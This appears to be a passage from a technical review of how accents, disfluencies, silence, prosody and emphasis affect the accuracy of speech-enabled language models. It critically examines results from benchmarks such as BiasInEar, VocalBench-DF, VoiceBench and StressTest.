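Question length may help explain why synthetic accents did less harm than real ones. The questions with real accents averaged 7 words, while those with synthetic accents averaged 16. A single misheard word is more likely to lose essential information in a shorter question.

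Wei and colleagues' BiasInEar results, published in February 2026, show an even smaller effect of synthetic accents. The nine models were four versions of Gemini Flash, two of Gemma 3n, two of Voxtral, and Phi-4. Each question had up to 28 versions, one for each combination of accent, voice and option order. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the following accuracies, in percent:

| Accent | Female voice | Male voice | Female voice, options reversed | Male voice, options reversed |
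|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 80.00 | 82.00 | 78.50 | 79.75 |
| British English | 81.25 | 81.00 | 76.75 | 78.50 |
| Indian English | 80.50 | 80.00 | 78.25 | 79.25 |
| Beijing Mandarin | 66.75 | 62.75 | 64.00 | 61.50 |
| Northeastern Mandarin | 64.50 | 64.75 | 57.75 | 61.25 |
| Seoul Korean | 63.75 | 63.00 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Jeolla Korean | 63.50 | 61.50 | 58.50 | 61.00 |

Average scores over the four columns were between 79.4 and 80.1% for the three English accents. None of the nine models did better on the Indian accent than on the American one, and the gaps ranged from 0 to 1.8 points. This hints at a small real effect, but every model received the same recordings, so a few badly synthesised clips could have produced the same pattern.

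Scores were also similar for the male and female voices, and neither was consistently higher. The largest gap in the table is 4 points, for Beijing Mandarin with the options in their original order. There was only one voice of each gender, so even a consistent gap could have come from some other difference between the two voices.

Accuracy was about 17 points lower in Chinese and Korean than in English. Changing the language replaces every word as well as changing the sound, and a model's knowledge or reasoning may be weaker in Korean than in English. The gap therefore doesn't measure robustness to changes of sound, although recognition errors may contribute to it.

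The stability measures show a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues used APES, which measures how much the spread of a model's answers changes between conditions. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash's APES was 0.103 for voice gender, 0.156 for accent and 0.182 for language. Four other models also had the lowest APES for voice gender and the highest for language.

The gap between gender and accent may be partly an artefact of the number of recordings. APES tends to be higher when it is calculated from fewer recordings, and here each accent has only two per question, while each gender has seven. Language has four to six recordings per level, so the number of recordings can't explain why it scored higher than accent.

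Reversing the options also made answers less stable, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in all 14 combinations of accent and voice. Reversal uses the same clips, so it isn't a change of sound either. Models were also sensitive to language and option order with written questions, but less so than with speech. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reversing the options gave an APES of 0.085 in writing and 0.173 in speech. The comparison is rough because written questions have no accents or voices and so come in fewer versions.

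*CARB* (2026) tests speech recognisers on real recordings of native speakers and learners of English. Error rates were roughly twice as high for heavily accented speech as for native speech, with ratios between 1.4 and 2.3. Whisper, the best recogniser tested, still made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that human tutors had judged acceptable.

### Errors of inference in accented speech

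A model can recognise every word and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Afrispeech Semantics* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested this with recordings in African accents. One task paired short recordings of names, numbers and voice commands with two kinds of written statement. Some statements could be judged true or false from the words alone. Others were lures, meant to elicit unsupported guesses, for instance about the speaker's background.

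| Model | Word-based statements accepted | Lures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 97.75% | 96.75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 98.25% | 81.50% |
| GAMA | 68.25% | 58.75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 84.50% | 55.25% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.50% | 41.50% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 88.75% | 33.25% |
| SALMONN | 3.50% | 1.50% |

Okocha and Grant call the share of lures a model accepts its "bias rate", but this rate depends heavily on how readily the model agrees with any statement. Audio Flamingo 2 accepted nearly every statement of either kind, and SALMONN rejected nearly every one. The difference between the two columns is more informative. It is about 55 points for Qwen2-Audio, 54 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 1 for Audio Flamingo 2.

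Okocha and Grant conclude that models often infer different meanings from equivalent sentences in different accents. Their results don't establish this, because the study doesn't compare the same sentence in two accents. A model that guesses that a speaker works at a university might make the same guess whatever the speaker's accent.

Another of their tasks supports the simpler explanation. Models had to decide whether a statement followed from a recording, contradicted it, or did neither. Audio Flamingo 3 correctly labelled 98% of the statements that followed but only 4% of those that did neither. Testing whether accent makes this worse would require recordings of the same sentences in several accents, with the same statements for each.

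### What is known about newer models

The tests above that compare answers to the same questions across accents, speeds and pitches include no models newer than 2025. Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 include newer systems, but they measure something else.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (November 2026) tests dictation. GPT-Live's word error rate rose from 7.3% on English recorded in quiet to 8.8% on whispered English, while Gemini's fell from 6.9% to 5.0%. The error rate of Zoom's recogniser rose from 7.4% to 34.7%, mostly because it left words out of the whispered speech. So accuracy on clear speech doesn't guarantee accuracy on unusual speech. Both GPT-Live and Gemini made fewer errors with a fan running than in quiet, so those recordings probably differed in more than the noise.

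*τ-Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to a stability test because it gives GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice the same 200 tasks in regular, noise-heavy and speech-heavy conditions. The voice agents must collect details from a simulated caller, and in half of the calls their instructions tell them when to ask for spellings and read details back. Success therefore depends on both how accurately an agent hears and how well it recovers from mishearing.

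*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports overall VoiceBench scores for recent models, including GPT-Realtime-2. The overall score averages VoiceBench's ordinary question sets and leaves out its tests of speaker and environment. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) includes accents and speaking styles in its scenarios for voice agents but, as the paper notes, doesn't isolate their effects.

### Does the speech encoder decide robustness?

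Chen and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the speech encoder and that further end-to-end training may add little. Their evidence is that models with the same encoder, such as Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, declined in much the same way, and that VITA, the only one of the six systems without a Whisper encoder, was the most fragile under many of the changes.

The comparison with VITA is weak evidence on its own, because VITA also differs in its language model and training. Similar curves for the other models could also mean that the altered recordings became hard for any system at about the same point.

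A better test changes one part of the system and keeps the rest fixed. In *PolySpeech-100*, Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) paired two speech recognisers with four language models and gave each pair multiple-choice questions in ten major languages and 19 Chinese dialects. The table shows accuracy on the major languages and on the dialects. The percentages in brackets are the share of above-chance accuracy that remained on the dialects.

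| Language model | With Whisper: major languages → dialects | With Qwen3-ASR: major languages → dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 59.8 (63%) | 84.3 → 73.9 (83%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7 → 62.6 (64%) | 81.8 → 72.4 (83%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7 → 46.9 (58%) | 66.8 → 58.3 (80%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 → 45.0 (58%) | 57.0 → 49.4 (76%) |

The share of above-chance accuracy that each pair kept depended much more on the recogniser than on the language model. Pairs with Whisper kept 58 to 64%, and pairs with Qwen3-ASR kept 76 to 83%. This supports a broader version of Chen and colleagues' claim, that the part that turns sound into words largely determines how well a system copes with unfamiliar speech.

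A recogniser has a decoder as well as an encoder, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. Yang and colleagues also rewrote the questions in dialect vocabulary, so the words changed along with the sound. Finally, they used both recognisers, among others, to screen the synthetic speech, which may have removed some of the recordings these two transcribed least accurately.

Training data probably explains much of the difference between encoders. The two recognisers are about the same size, but Qwen3-ASR was probably trained on more Chinese dialect speech. Chen and colleagues attribute VITA's weakness to an encoder trained on less speech. *Mind the Accent Gap* found that fine-tuned recognisers narrowed the gap on telephone speech, the kind of speech they were fine-tuned on. A better encoder may therefore often be one trained on more of the relevant kind of speech.

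Systems with the same encoder can differ in stability, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation. VoiceBench's cascade and LLaMA-Omni both use Whisper's encoder and Llama 3.1 8B. Across the five synthetic voices, the cascade's scores ranged from 4.43 to 4.73, while LLaMA-Omni's ranged from 3.54 to 4.03. The cascade also uses Whisper's decoder, which may account for some of its advantage.

*Late Breaking Results* (2026) compares two versions of a robot model that follows spoken commands. Both used the same Whisper encoder, which stayed fixed during training. On one set of tasks, the version with a separate audio adapter succeeded 86.0% of the time with the training voices and 84.8% with new accents, while the simpler version fell from 69.0% to 38.0%. On the other set, however, the simpler version lost 0.6 percentage points and the adapter version lost 3.8. The new voices also came from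 different speech-synthesis software, so accent may not be the only cause of these drops.

Wei and colleagues made one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more stable without changing its encoder. Asking it to reason step by step raised the agreement between its answers across accents, measured by Fleiss' kappa, by about 20%, and having it transcribe the question before answering also helped. Some of the instability must therefore arise after the encoder, when the model decides on an answer.

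The effect of model size is harder to assess. In the three model families that Wei and colleagues compared, the larger model was more stable across accents and voices. But larger models also tend to be more accurate, and an accurate model has fewer answers that can change. On the English questions with the options in their original order, Voxtral Small scored about 80% and the smaller Voxtral Mini about 50%. The larger models may be more stable only because they are more certain of their answers.

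The effect of transcription errors also depends on the question. In Chen and colleagues' cascade, answer quality generally fell as errors rose, but at word error rates of around 50% it could still differ by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale. Some questions can still be answered with half their words missing, while others depend on a single name. A benchmark of long questions with plenty of context can therefore make every encoder look robust.

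To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train several models that differ only in the encoder, then test them on questions of similar length and difficulty. They would also need to vary the language model while keeping the encoder fixed. Yang and colleagues' experiment does this for cascades, whose parts are easy to exchange. In an end-to-end model, changing the encoder means retraining at least the adapter, so the same comparison takes much more computation.

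## Pauses, fillers, repetitions and mispronunciations

Unlike a new voice or a noisier room, which leaves the words of a question unchanged, hesitations and slips of the tongue add or distort sounds, and the model has to work out which ones to ignore. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues used VocalBench-DF to test how well models do this. They played its questions to 22 end-to-end models and several cascades, with and without nine kinds of alteration.

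The table gives relative accuracy at medium severity, where 1.00 means as many right answers as on the clean recordings. A "reback" adds irrelevant sentences after the question, and a "restart" adds them before it.

| Alteration | Average of 22 models | Lowest to highest | Kimi-Audio | Whisper + GPT-4o | Listeners' clarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.76 | 0.53–0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
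| Fillers | 0.89 | 0.70–0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Silent pauses | 0.90 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Correction | 0.74 | 0.18–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reback | 0.90 | 0.60–1.05 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Restart | 0.48 | 0.17–1.03 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| White noise | 0.88 | 0.20–0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Background music | 0.97 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Other people talking | 0.88 | 0.75–0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
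| All nine | 0.82 | 0.64–0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Fillers and silent pauses reduced the average model's number of right answers by about a tenth, and repetition reduced it by about a quarter. Under repetition, relative accuracy among the open models ranged from 0.53 for Qwen2-Audio to 0.91 for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, and GPT-4o-audio reached 0.94. Kimi-Audio had the highest overall relative accuracy, at 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o. The cascade still gave far more right answers, because its accuracy before the changes was 60.7%, compared with 45.5% for Kimi-Audio.

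Liu and colleagues compare the models' 0.82 with a "human score" of 0.97, but these numbers measure different things. For the human score, raters listened to a tenth of the recordings of each type and gave each one 1, 0.5 or 0 points for how clearly the meaning came across. Their ratings are good evidence that the meaning survived, but because the raters didn't answer the questions, the score doesn't show how many questions people would have got right.

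The table's score of 0.20 for GPT-4o-audio under white noise is doubtful, because the detailed results for the same model give 0.99 for white noise at this level and 0.20 for both background music and reback. Some rows were probably swapped. Among the other models, the lowest score for white noise is 0.81.

### Repeated sounds and repeated words

The repetition score combines repeated words, which reduced accuracy only slightly, with repeated sounds, which reduced it much more. When Liu and colleagues repeated only whole words, as in "Which-which river-river", the models kept 95% of their accuracy on average. Repeating the first sound of a word lowered this to 72%, and repeating sounds anywhere in a word to 65%.

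Repeating a sound, unlike repeating a whole word, can produce a different word. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B was given a question about the highest mountain in the contiguous United States that began "What is t-the h-h-h-highest". It apparently mistook the fragments for "Tahoe", replying that Tahoe is not a mountain peak before correctly naming Mount Whitney. When asked about the most populous "A-african cou-country", the same model answered South Africa instead of Nigeria and referred to "African co-countries".

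Cascades also lose accuracy when sounds are repeated. With repetitions anywhere in the word, the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 0.69 of its accuracy, and nine of the 22 end-to-end models kept a larger share. Replacing Whisper with Wav2Vec, an older and generally weaker recogniser, raised the figure to 0.77. The Wav2Vec cascade was slightly less accurate without the repetitions, at 58.1%, but more accurate with them, at about 45% compared with 42%.

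This result is surprising because Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger recognisers make a system more stable, which holds for most of their alterations. With severe pauses, for example, the Wav2Vec cascade kept 0.66 of its accuracy and the Whisper cascade kept 0.88. The exception may come from how the two recognisers transcribe speech. Wav2Vec transcribes sounds letter by letter, while Whisper also predicts which words are likely to come next, so it may replace a fragment with a plausible wrong word. GPT-4o may repair "cou country" more easily than a real word that doesn't belong.

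The next table shows how three systems coped with increasing severity. Each cell gives relative accuracy at the mild, medium and severe levels.

| Alteration | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Whisper + GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words repeated | 1.02 / 1.00 / 1.03 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
| First sounds repeated | 0.95 / 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.79 / 0.71 |
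| Fillers | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.93 |
| Silent pauses | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.88 |

The probability of a repetition rises from 0.6 at the mild level to 0.8 at the severe level, and the settings for fillers and pauses rise too. Even the medium level is heavy for everyday speech, so the mild column is probably the most relevant to ordinary speakers. In that column, both Kimi-Audio and the cascade lost almost nothing except when sounds were repeated.

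People who have Parkinson's disease or have had a stroke may speak much less fluently, but all of the benchmark's speech is synthetic. The raters judged whether the meaning was clear, not whether "ca-ca-capital" in a synthetic voice resembles the way such a speaker would say it. The large losses are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would fail these speakers, though they are a good reason to test with recordings of them.

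### One "uh" or one wrong sound

Chen and colleagues tested smaller changes in VoiceBench. The table shows how much the scores fell, in percent, for each kind of error that GPT-4o added to the questions. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Error | Average of six systems | Cascade | LLaMA-Omni | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mispronunciation ("phenomemon") | 20.3 | 14.5 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| Self-repair ("the nocebo, I mean, the placebo") | 12.6 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
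| Interjection ("Well, …") | 10.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 13.9 |
| Filled pause ("uh") | 10.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.9 |
| Repeated word ("the the the") | 9.3 | −0.5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| False start ("I was thinking…") | 3.3 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Grammar error | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

These percentages understate the losses because the lowest possible score is 1, not 0. Mispronunciation lowered the average score by 20%, from 3.74 to 2.98, but this was 28% of the largest possible drop, from 3.74 to 1.

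Mispronunciation was the only error that badly hurt the cascade. Chen and colleagues explain that a mispronounced word often becomes a wrong word in the transcript, and that language models handle wrong words less well than bad grammar, which is common in their training text. The size of the loss also depends on how much GPT-4o distorted each word. "Phenomemon" is easy to recognize, but if even a human listener would be unsure of some words, not all of the loss is due to a weakness in the model.

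VoiceBench's "pause" is a spoken "uh", so it should be compared with the fillers in VocalBench-DF, not the silent pauses. Two models, Qwen2-Audio and Mini-Omni, appear in both benchmarks. The filled pause lowered VoiceBench scores by 14% for Qwen2-Audio and 18% for Mini-Omni, and medium fillers reduced their correct answers in VocalBench-DF by 26% and 30%.

The VoiceBench results also weaken the previous section's idea that the speech encoder determines how robust a model is. DiVA, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio all use the encoder from Whisper large-v3, but a filled pause lowered their scores by 6.1%, 1.6% and 13.9% respectively. Models with this encoder declined together under noise and changes of speed, but not with filled pauses. The difference must come from the parts of the model after the encoder or from how each developer trained the model.

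It is less clear why a "Well" at the start of a question hurts Qwen2-Audio's performance as much as a word said three times. Chen and colleagues suggest that disfluencies act as irrelevant content, which is known to distract language models. But a false start adds more irrelevant words than "Well" does, and it hurt performance much less.

### When the added words compete with the question

VocalBench-DF's corrections, which put withdrawn questions before the real one, test whether a model answers the right question, even though every word may be audible. VocalNet-1B, for example, was given two other questions, the second about the capital of France, then a correction, then "Who was the first president of the United States?" It answered that the capital of France is Paris, so it had evidently understood the second question but answered it despite the correction.

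Several results suggest the language model matters more here than the sound. Models with up to 3 billion parameters kept an average of 52% of their accuracy after corrections, while those with more than 8 billion kept 89%. GPT-4o, given Whisper's transcripts, kept 99%.

Text models make the same mistake. For *DISFL-QA* (2021), Gupta, Xu and colleagues had language experts add corrections and restarts to about 12,000 written questions about Wikipedia passages. One question became "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy not Norse?" The text model T5 answered "Denmark" instead of "France". Its overall score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 89.6 to 61.6 out of 100. Much of the drop came from T5 labelling answerable questions as unanswerable. The score of a version that always had to answer fell less, from 93.7 to 80.4.

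T5 is an old model, and GPT-4o's score of 0.99 shows that newer text models can handle simple corrections. But a spoken language model can contain a capable text model and still handle corrections poorly. LLaMA-Omni has the same language model as the VoiceBench cascade, yet self-repairs lowered its score by 17.9% and the cascade's by only 2.8%. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni, which was trained further to handle speech, also scored more than 11 points below the original Llama on written tasks. That training may therefore have caused some of its trouble with repairs.

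Corrections in real conversation are harder for models than the synthetic ones. For *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), 47 people recorded unscripted conversations with pauses, rambling and changes of mind, such as "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." On the tasks that tested such corrections, models passed only 18% of the time on average. The rate is low partly because contributors kept talking until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, so the dataset contains only conversations that a strong model had already got wrong.

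Gosai and colleagues then transcribed the users' speech and had a synthetic voice read it out, which made the speech slower and more orderly. On the editing tasks, the pass rate of models that answer in text rose from 30.2% to 33.7%, so the natural delivery explains only a small part of the failures. Most of the difficulty is in keeping track of the edits. For models that answer in speech, the pass rate fell from 14.9% to 12.9%, which the researchers couldn't explain.

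### Corrections that come too late

VocalBench-DF gives the model a complete recording, but a live assistant has to decide what to do while the user is still speaking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 recordings of 12 people asking voice agents for tasks such as booking flights or changing a payment account. An agent succeeded at a task only if it used the right tools with the right details.

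GPT-Realtime succeeded on 59% of requests with a self-correction, while a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o succeeded on 18%. In VocalBench-DF, by contrast, such a cascade was almost unaffected by corrections. Lin and colleagues suggest that Whisper may finish its transcript before the correction arrives, so the correction never reaches GPT-4o.

End-to-end agents can make a similar mistake if they act too early, even when they can understand corrections. In one request, the user changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the user had finished. Of the six agents, only GPT-Realtime handled the whole request correctly.

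The sample is small. The success rates for self-corrections match 10 and 3 successes out of 17, so different results on a few recordings could change them substantially. The test also has no fluent versions of the requests, so it can't show how much a correction or a pause lowered an agent's success rate. Requests with silent pauses had success rates between 33% and 56%, but those requests may have been harder than others.

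### Why some models fail after a restart

Restarts split the VocalBench-DF models into two groups. At the medium level, eight models kept 87% to 103% of their accuracy, and the other fourteen kept 17% to 29%. Liu and colleagues think the second group focuses on the irrelevant opening and fails to reconcile it with the question that follows.

In their example of a failure, the speaker talks about birds, memory and mountain climbing, then says "Let's start over" and asks for the highest peak in North America. VocalNet-qwen25-7B replies with remarks on the diversity of human interests and asks what motivates people to climb mountains. Nothing in the reply refers to the question, so the model may never have received it.

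The results for the three levels of restart, and for a medium reback, point the same way.

| System | Restart, 28 s | Restart, 45 s | Restart, 54 s | Reback, 68 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VocalNet-qwen25-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-Omni2-7B | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| VocalNet-8B | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Whisper + GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

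Whisper's encoder processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, so a system must split longer recordings. Chen and colleagues limited VoiceBench recordings to 30 seconds because several voice assistants have similar constraints. A model that keeps only the first 30 seconds loses the question in a 45-second restart, where the question comes last, but keeps it in a 68-second reback, where the question comes first. VocalNet-qwen25-7B and LLaMA-Omni2-7B fit this pattern closely.

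A cut-off could also explain why these models still got some answers right. In another example, the irrelevant opening mentions trying to remember the capital of Greenland, and the question is "What is the capital of Greenland?" A model could answer "Nuuk" from the opening alone.

This explanation is unproven, because Liu and colleagues didn't test for a cut-off. Eleven of the fourteen models that collapsed use a Whisper encoder, but the other three, all versions of Qwen3-Omni, use a different one. If a cut-off caused those failures too, it may have been in the settings used to run the models. A simple test would be to play 45 seconds of silence before the question. Silence contains no false start to mislead the model, so if it still failed, the cause would be the length.

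The cause of the collapse on restarts matters because restarts strongly affect the overall ranking. VocalNet-qwen25-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B have the same language model and encoder but average 0.84 and 0.94, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to better training. Without restarts, their averages are 0.91 and 0.94, and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's rises from 0.88 to 0.95, level with the Whisper and GPT-4o cascade. If a cut-off caused the collapse, most of the apparent gap between these systems is unrelated to disfluency.

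Severe rebacks have a similar problem. They last 95 seconds, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to models forgetting the start of a long recording. But the cascade's score also fell, from 1.01 at the medium level to 0.52, and GPT-4o is unlikely to forget the start of a transcript of a few hundred words. Kimi-Audio's score fell almost identically, from 1.05 to 0.51. The score of VocalNet-8B, which may have processed only the first 30 seconds, hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68). A fault somewhere after the question in about half of the severe recordings would produce this pattern.

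### Silence beside a written question

Medium silent pauses reduced some models' correct answers by almost a fifth, even though the pauses add no words. This may be because the silence breaks up the sentence, or because extra audio, even silence, makes the model less accurate.

In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) isolated the second effect by giving six models questions entirely in writing. The questions covered arithmetic (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and a wide range of subjects (MMLU). The models received them first as text alone and then with an unrelated recording, which was five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint noise, or everyday sounds such as rain or animal calls.

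Accuracy usually fell a little, but many more answers changed. Li and colleagues measured these changes with an "influence rate", the share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% both without audio and with silence, but 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong, half in each direction. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

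Silence adds to the input these models process. Phi-4-Multimodal's language model receives one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio, so five seconds of silence adds about 60 vectors. Whether the added audio was silence or noise mattered less than adding it at all. Replacing silence with noise changed the correctness of 5.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic answers, about half as many as adding the silence did.

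Longer recordings (tested from 1 to 30 seconds) and louder noise did more harm. Larger models were generally less affected. The influence rate also rose sharply with temperature, but random sampling changes answers even without audio. The influence rate includes those changes, so it overstates the effect of the sound at high temperatures. Still, accuracy fell more steeply with temperature when audio was present, which suggests that part of the effect is real.

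A pause can change a model's answer to a spoken question even when it doesn't disrupt the sentence. A tester can check for this by adding the same amount of silence after the question instead of in the middle.

Li and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first added the instruction "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information" before each question. The second was self-consistency, in which the model answers eight times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. The table shows the results with silence, in percent.

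| | No remedy | Instruction | Vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, arithmetic** | | | |
| Accuracy without audio | 79.2 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Accuracy with silence | 79.2 | 78.2 | 85.3 |
| Influence rate | 10.2 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| **Phi-4-Multimodal, science** | | | |
| Accuracy without audio | 78.8 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
| Accuracy with silence | 76.3 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| Influence rate | 15.7 | 11.0 | 10.8 |

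The instruction made Phi-4-Multimodal's science answers more stable but not more accurate, and it did not help Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic. Voting raised accuracy and lowered the influence rate for both models, but it required generating eight answers instead of one.

On the science questions, however, silence lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy by 2.6 points without voting and by 4.1 points with it. Voting can cancel changes that differ from one attempt to the next, but if silence pushes most of the eight attempts towards the same wrong answer, voting will select that answer.

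## Intonation, emphasis and emotional tone

Intonation, emphasis and emotional tone, unlike fillers and restarts, can change while the words stay the same. A model can safely ignore them in most factual questions, but not when the meaning depends on emphasis.

### Flattened and filtered speech

Chi and colleagues measured how much pitch and loudness help a model find answers in recorded passages. They used SLUE-SQA-5, which pairs spoken questions with passages from spoken Wikipedia articles, all in natural speech. They compared these recordings with flattened speech, which keeps pitch and loudness at their average, and with filtered speech, which is low-pass filtered to remove everything above 300 hertz.

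The answer to each question is a stretch of the passage. The frame-level F1 score measures how well the stretch a model picks overlaps the correct one:

F1 = 100 × 2 × overlap / (length of predicted stretch + length of correct stretch)

If the correct answer runs from 40 to 42 seconds and the model picks 41 to 44, the overlap is 1 second and the score is 100 × 2/(3 + 2) = 40.

Chi and colleagues trained separate models on natural, flattened and filtered speech, three times each, and tested every model on all three kinds of speech. The table gives the average scores.

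| Trained on | Tested on natural | Tested on flattened | Tested on filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 33.3 | 26.1 | 10.0 |
| Flattened speech | 26.7 | 32.4 | 8.9 |
| Filtered speech | 8.3 | 7.0 | 18.5 |

The score falls by 7.2 points when the speech is flattened, mostly because of the mismatch between training and testing. The model trained on flattened speech scored 32.4 on it, so flattened speech still contains nearly everything the task requires. Missing information can explain only about 0.9 points of the drop, less than the variation between training runs. An ordinary stability test would produce only the first row, which could be misread as evidence that the model needed the missing pitch and loudness.

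The second row supports this. The model trained on flattened speech lost 5.7 points when tested on natural speech, which contains all the information in flattened speech and more. On a smaller set of 408 hand-picked questions, missing information explains a larger share of the drop from natural to flattened speech (2.6 of 6.0 points), but the mismatch still explains most of it.

The mismatch probably arises when the system converts sound into its 1,000 codes. The encoder and the codes stay fixed, so flattened speech produces different codes for the same words, and only a language model trained on flattened speech learns those codes. Flattening loudness also leaves artefacts, such as very loud breaths. The experiment doesn't change timing, so it doesn't show that prosody as a whole adds little.

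Words still recognisable after filtering may account for some of the 18.5 points for filtered speech, since a speech recogniser trained on speech filtered the same way had a word error rate of only 57.5%. But they can't explain the whole score, because when Chi and colleagues lowered the filter's cut-off from 400 to 200 hertz, the word error rate rose from 49% to 80% and the question-answering score did not drop significantly.

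They also tested the models on passages paired with questions from other passages. On the hand-picked set, the score for filtered speech fell from 18.3 to 9.8, still above the 6.0 for white noise. Prosody alone seems to indicate where an answer is likely to be, perhaps because readers emphasise names and dates. The 8.5 points lost depended on having the right question. Prosody can hardly show which question belongs to which passage, so words that were still intelligible after filtering probably account for much of this difference.

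The type of speech code may be one reason models make so little use of prosody. Chi and colleagues took their codes from a deep layer of the encoder, where information about the words is strongest. In *PROSODYLM*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on nearly 30,000 hours of audiobooks using two common kinds of speech code, and found that the models learned little about prosody from this training alone.

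### Emphasis and emotion in reasoning questions

In *SpeechR*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether emphasis and emotion affect models' reasoning. They took a random tenth of their 3,366 spoken multiple-choice questions, which range from arithmetic to spotting scam messages, and synthesised each one plain, with emphasis, with emotion, and with both. To add emphasis, they raised the pitch by 30% (about 4.5 semitones) and slowed the speech by 30%. To add emotion, they had GPT-4o suggest a fitting tone, which the speech software applied.

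Accuracy changed little in any of the eleven models:

| Model | Plain | Stress | Emotion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.7% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 57.8% | 55.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 38.3% | 37.7% | 36.5% | 35.9% |
| Mellow | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 26.7% |
| GAMA-IT | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 19.5% |

The largest change was GAMA-IT's drop of 3.3 points with emotion. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mellow's gain comes from its two audio encoders, and that altered emphasis affects GPT-4o-audio's reasoning. Both results may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 334 questions, so GPT-4o-audio's 3-point gain with emotion is a net change of 10 questions. By McNemar's test, that change would be significant only if no more than 26 questions had switched between right and wrong. *SpeechR* reports only accuracy, so the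 number of switches is unknown.

### When emphasis changes the meaning

Readers vary a lot in which words they emphasise. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) analysed audiobooks in which software had rated the prominence of every word on three levels. When two people read the same text, only 63.8% of words got the same rating in both readings. Most of this variation presumably doesn't change the meaning, so a model should tolerate it.

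But in some sentences, such as the one about Lena and the bike, the meaning depends on the emphasis. For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) collected sentences like this and had a professional actor record each with at least two stress patterns. The model receives one recording and chooses between two interpretations.

Giving the same answer is an error when emphasis changes what a sentence means. If a test has two recordings of each sentence, with different meanings, a model that ignores emphasis gives the same answer to both, gets exactly one right, and scores 50%.

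| System | Correct interpretations |
|---|---|
| Human listeners | 92.6% |
| StresSLM (Qwen2-Audio fine-tuned on stress) | 86.2% |
| Stress detector + GPT-4o | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.2% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49.5% |

If each sentence has two recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score means it got both right for at least 55% of sentences (2 × 77.5 − 100) and gave the same answer to both recordings for up to 45%. The table's general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

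Detecting emphasis seems harder for these models than interpreting it. The text version of GPT-4o scored 86.2% when it received the transcript with the stressed words correctly marked, and nearly as much when a dedicated detector marked them. GPT-4o-audio, working from the recording, scored 17 points below the 86.2%. When Yosha and colleagues gave models the transcript and asked which words the speaker stressed, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 75% of the stressed words, but only 36% of the words it named were stressed.

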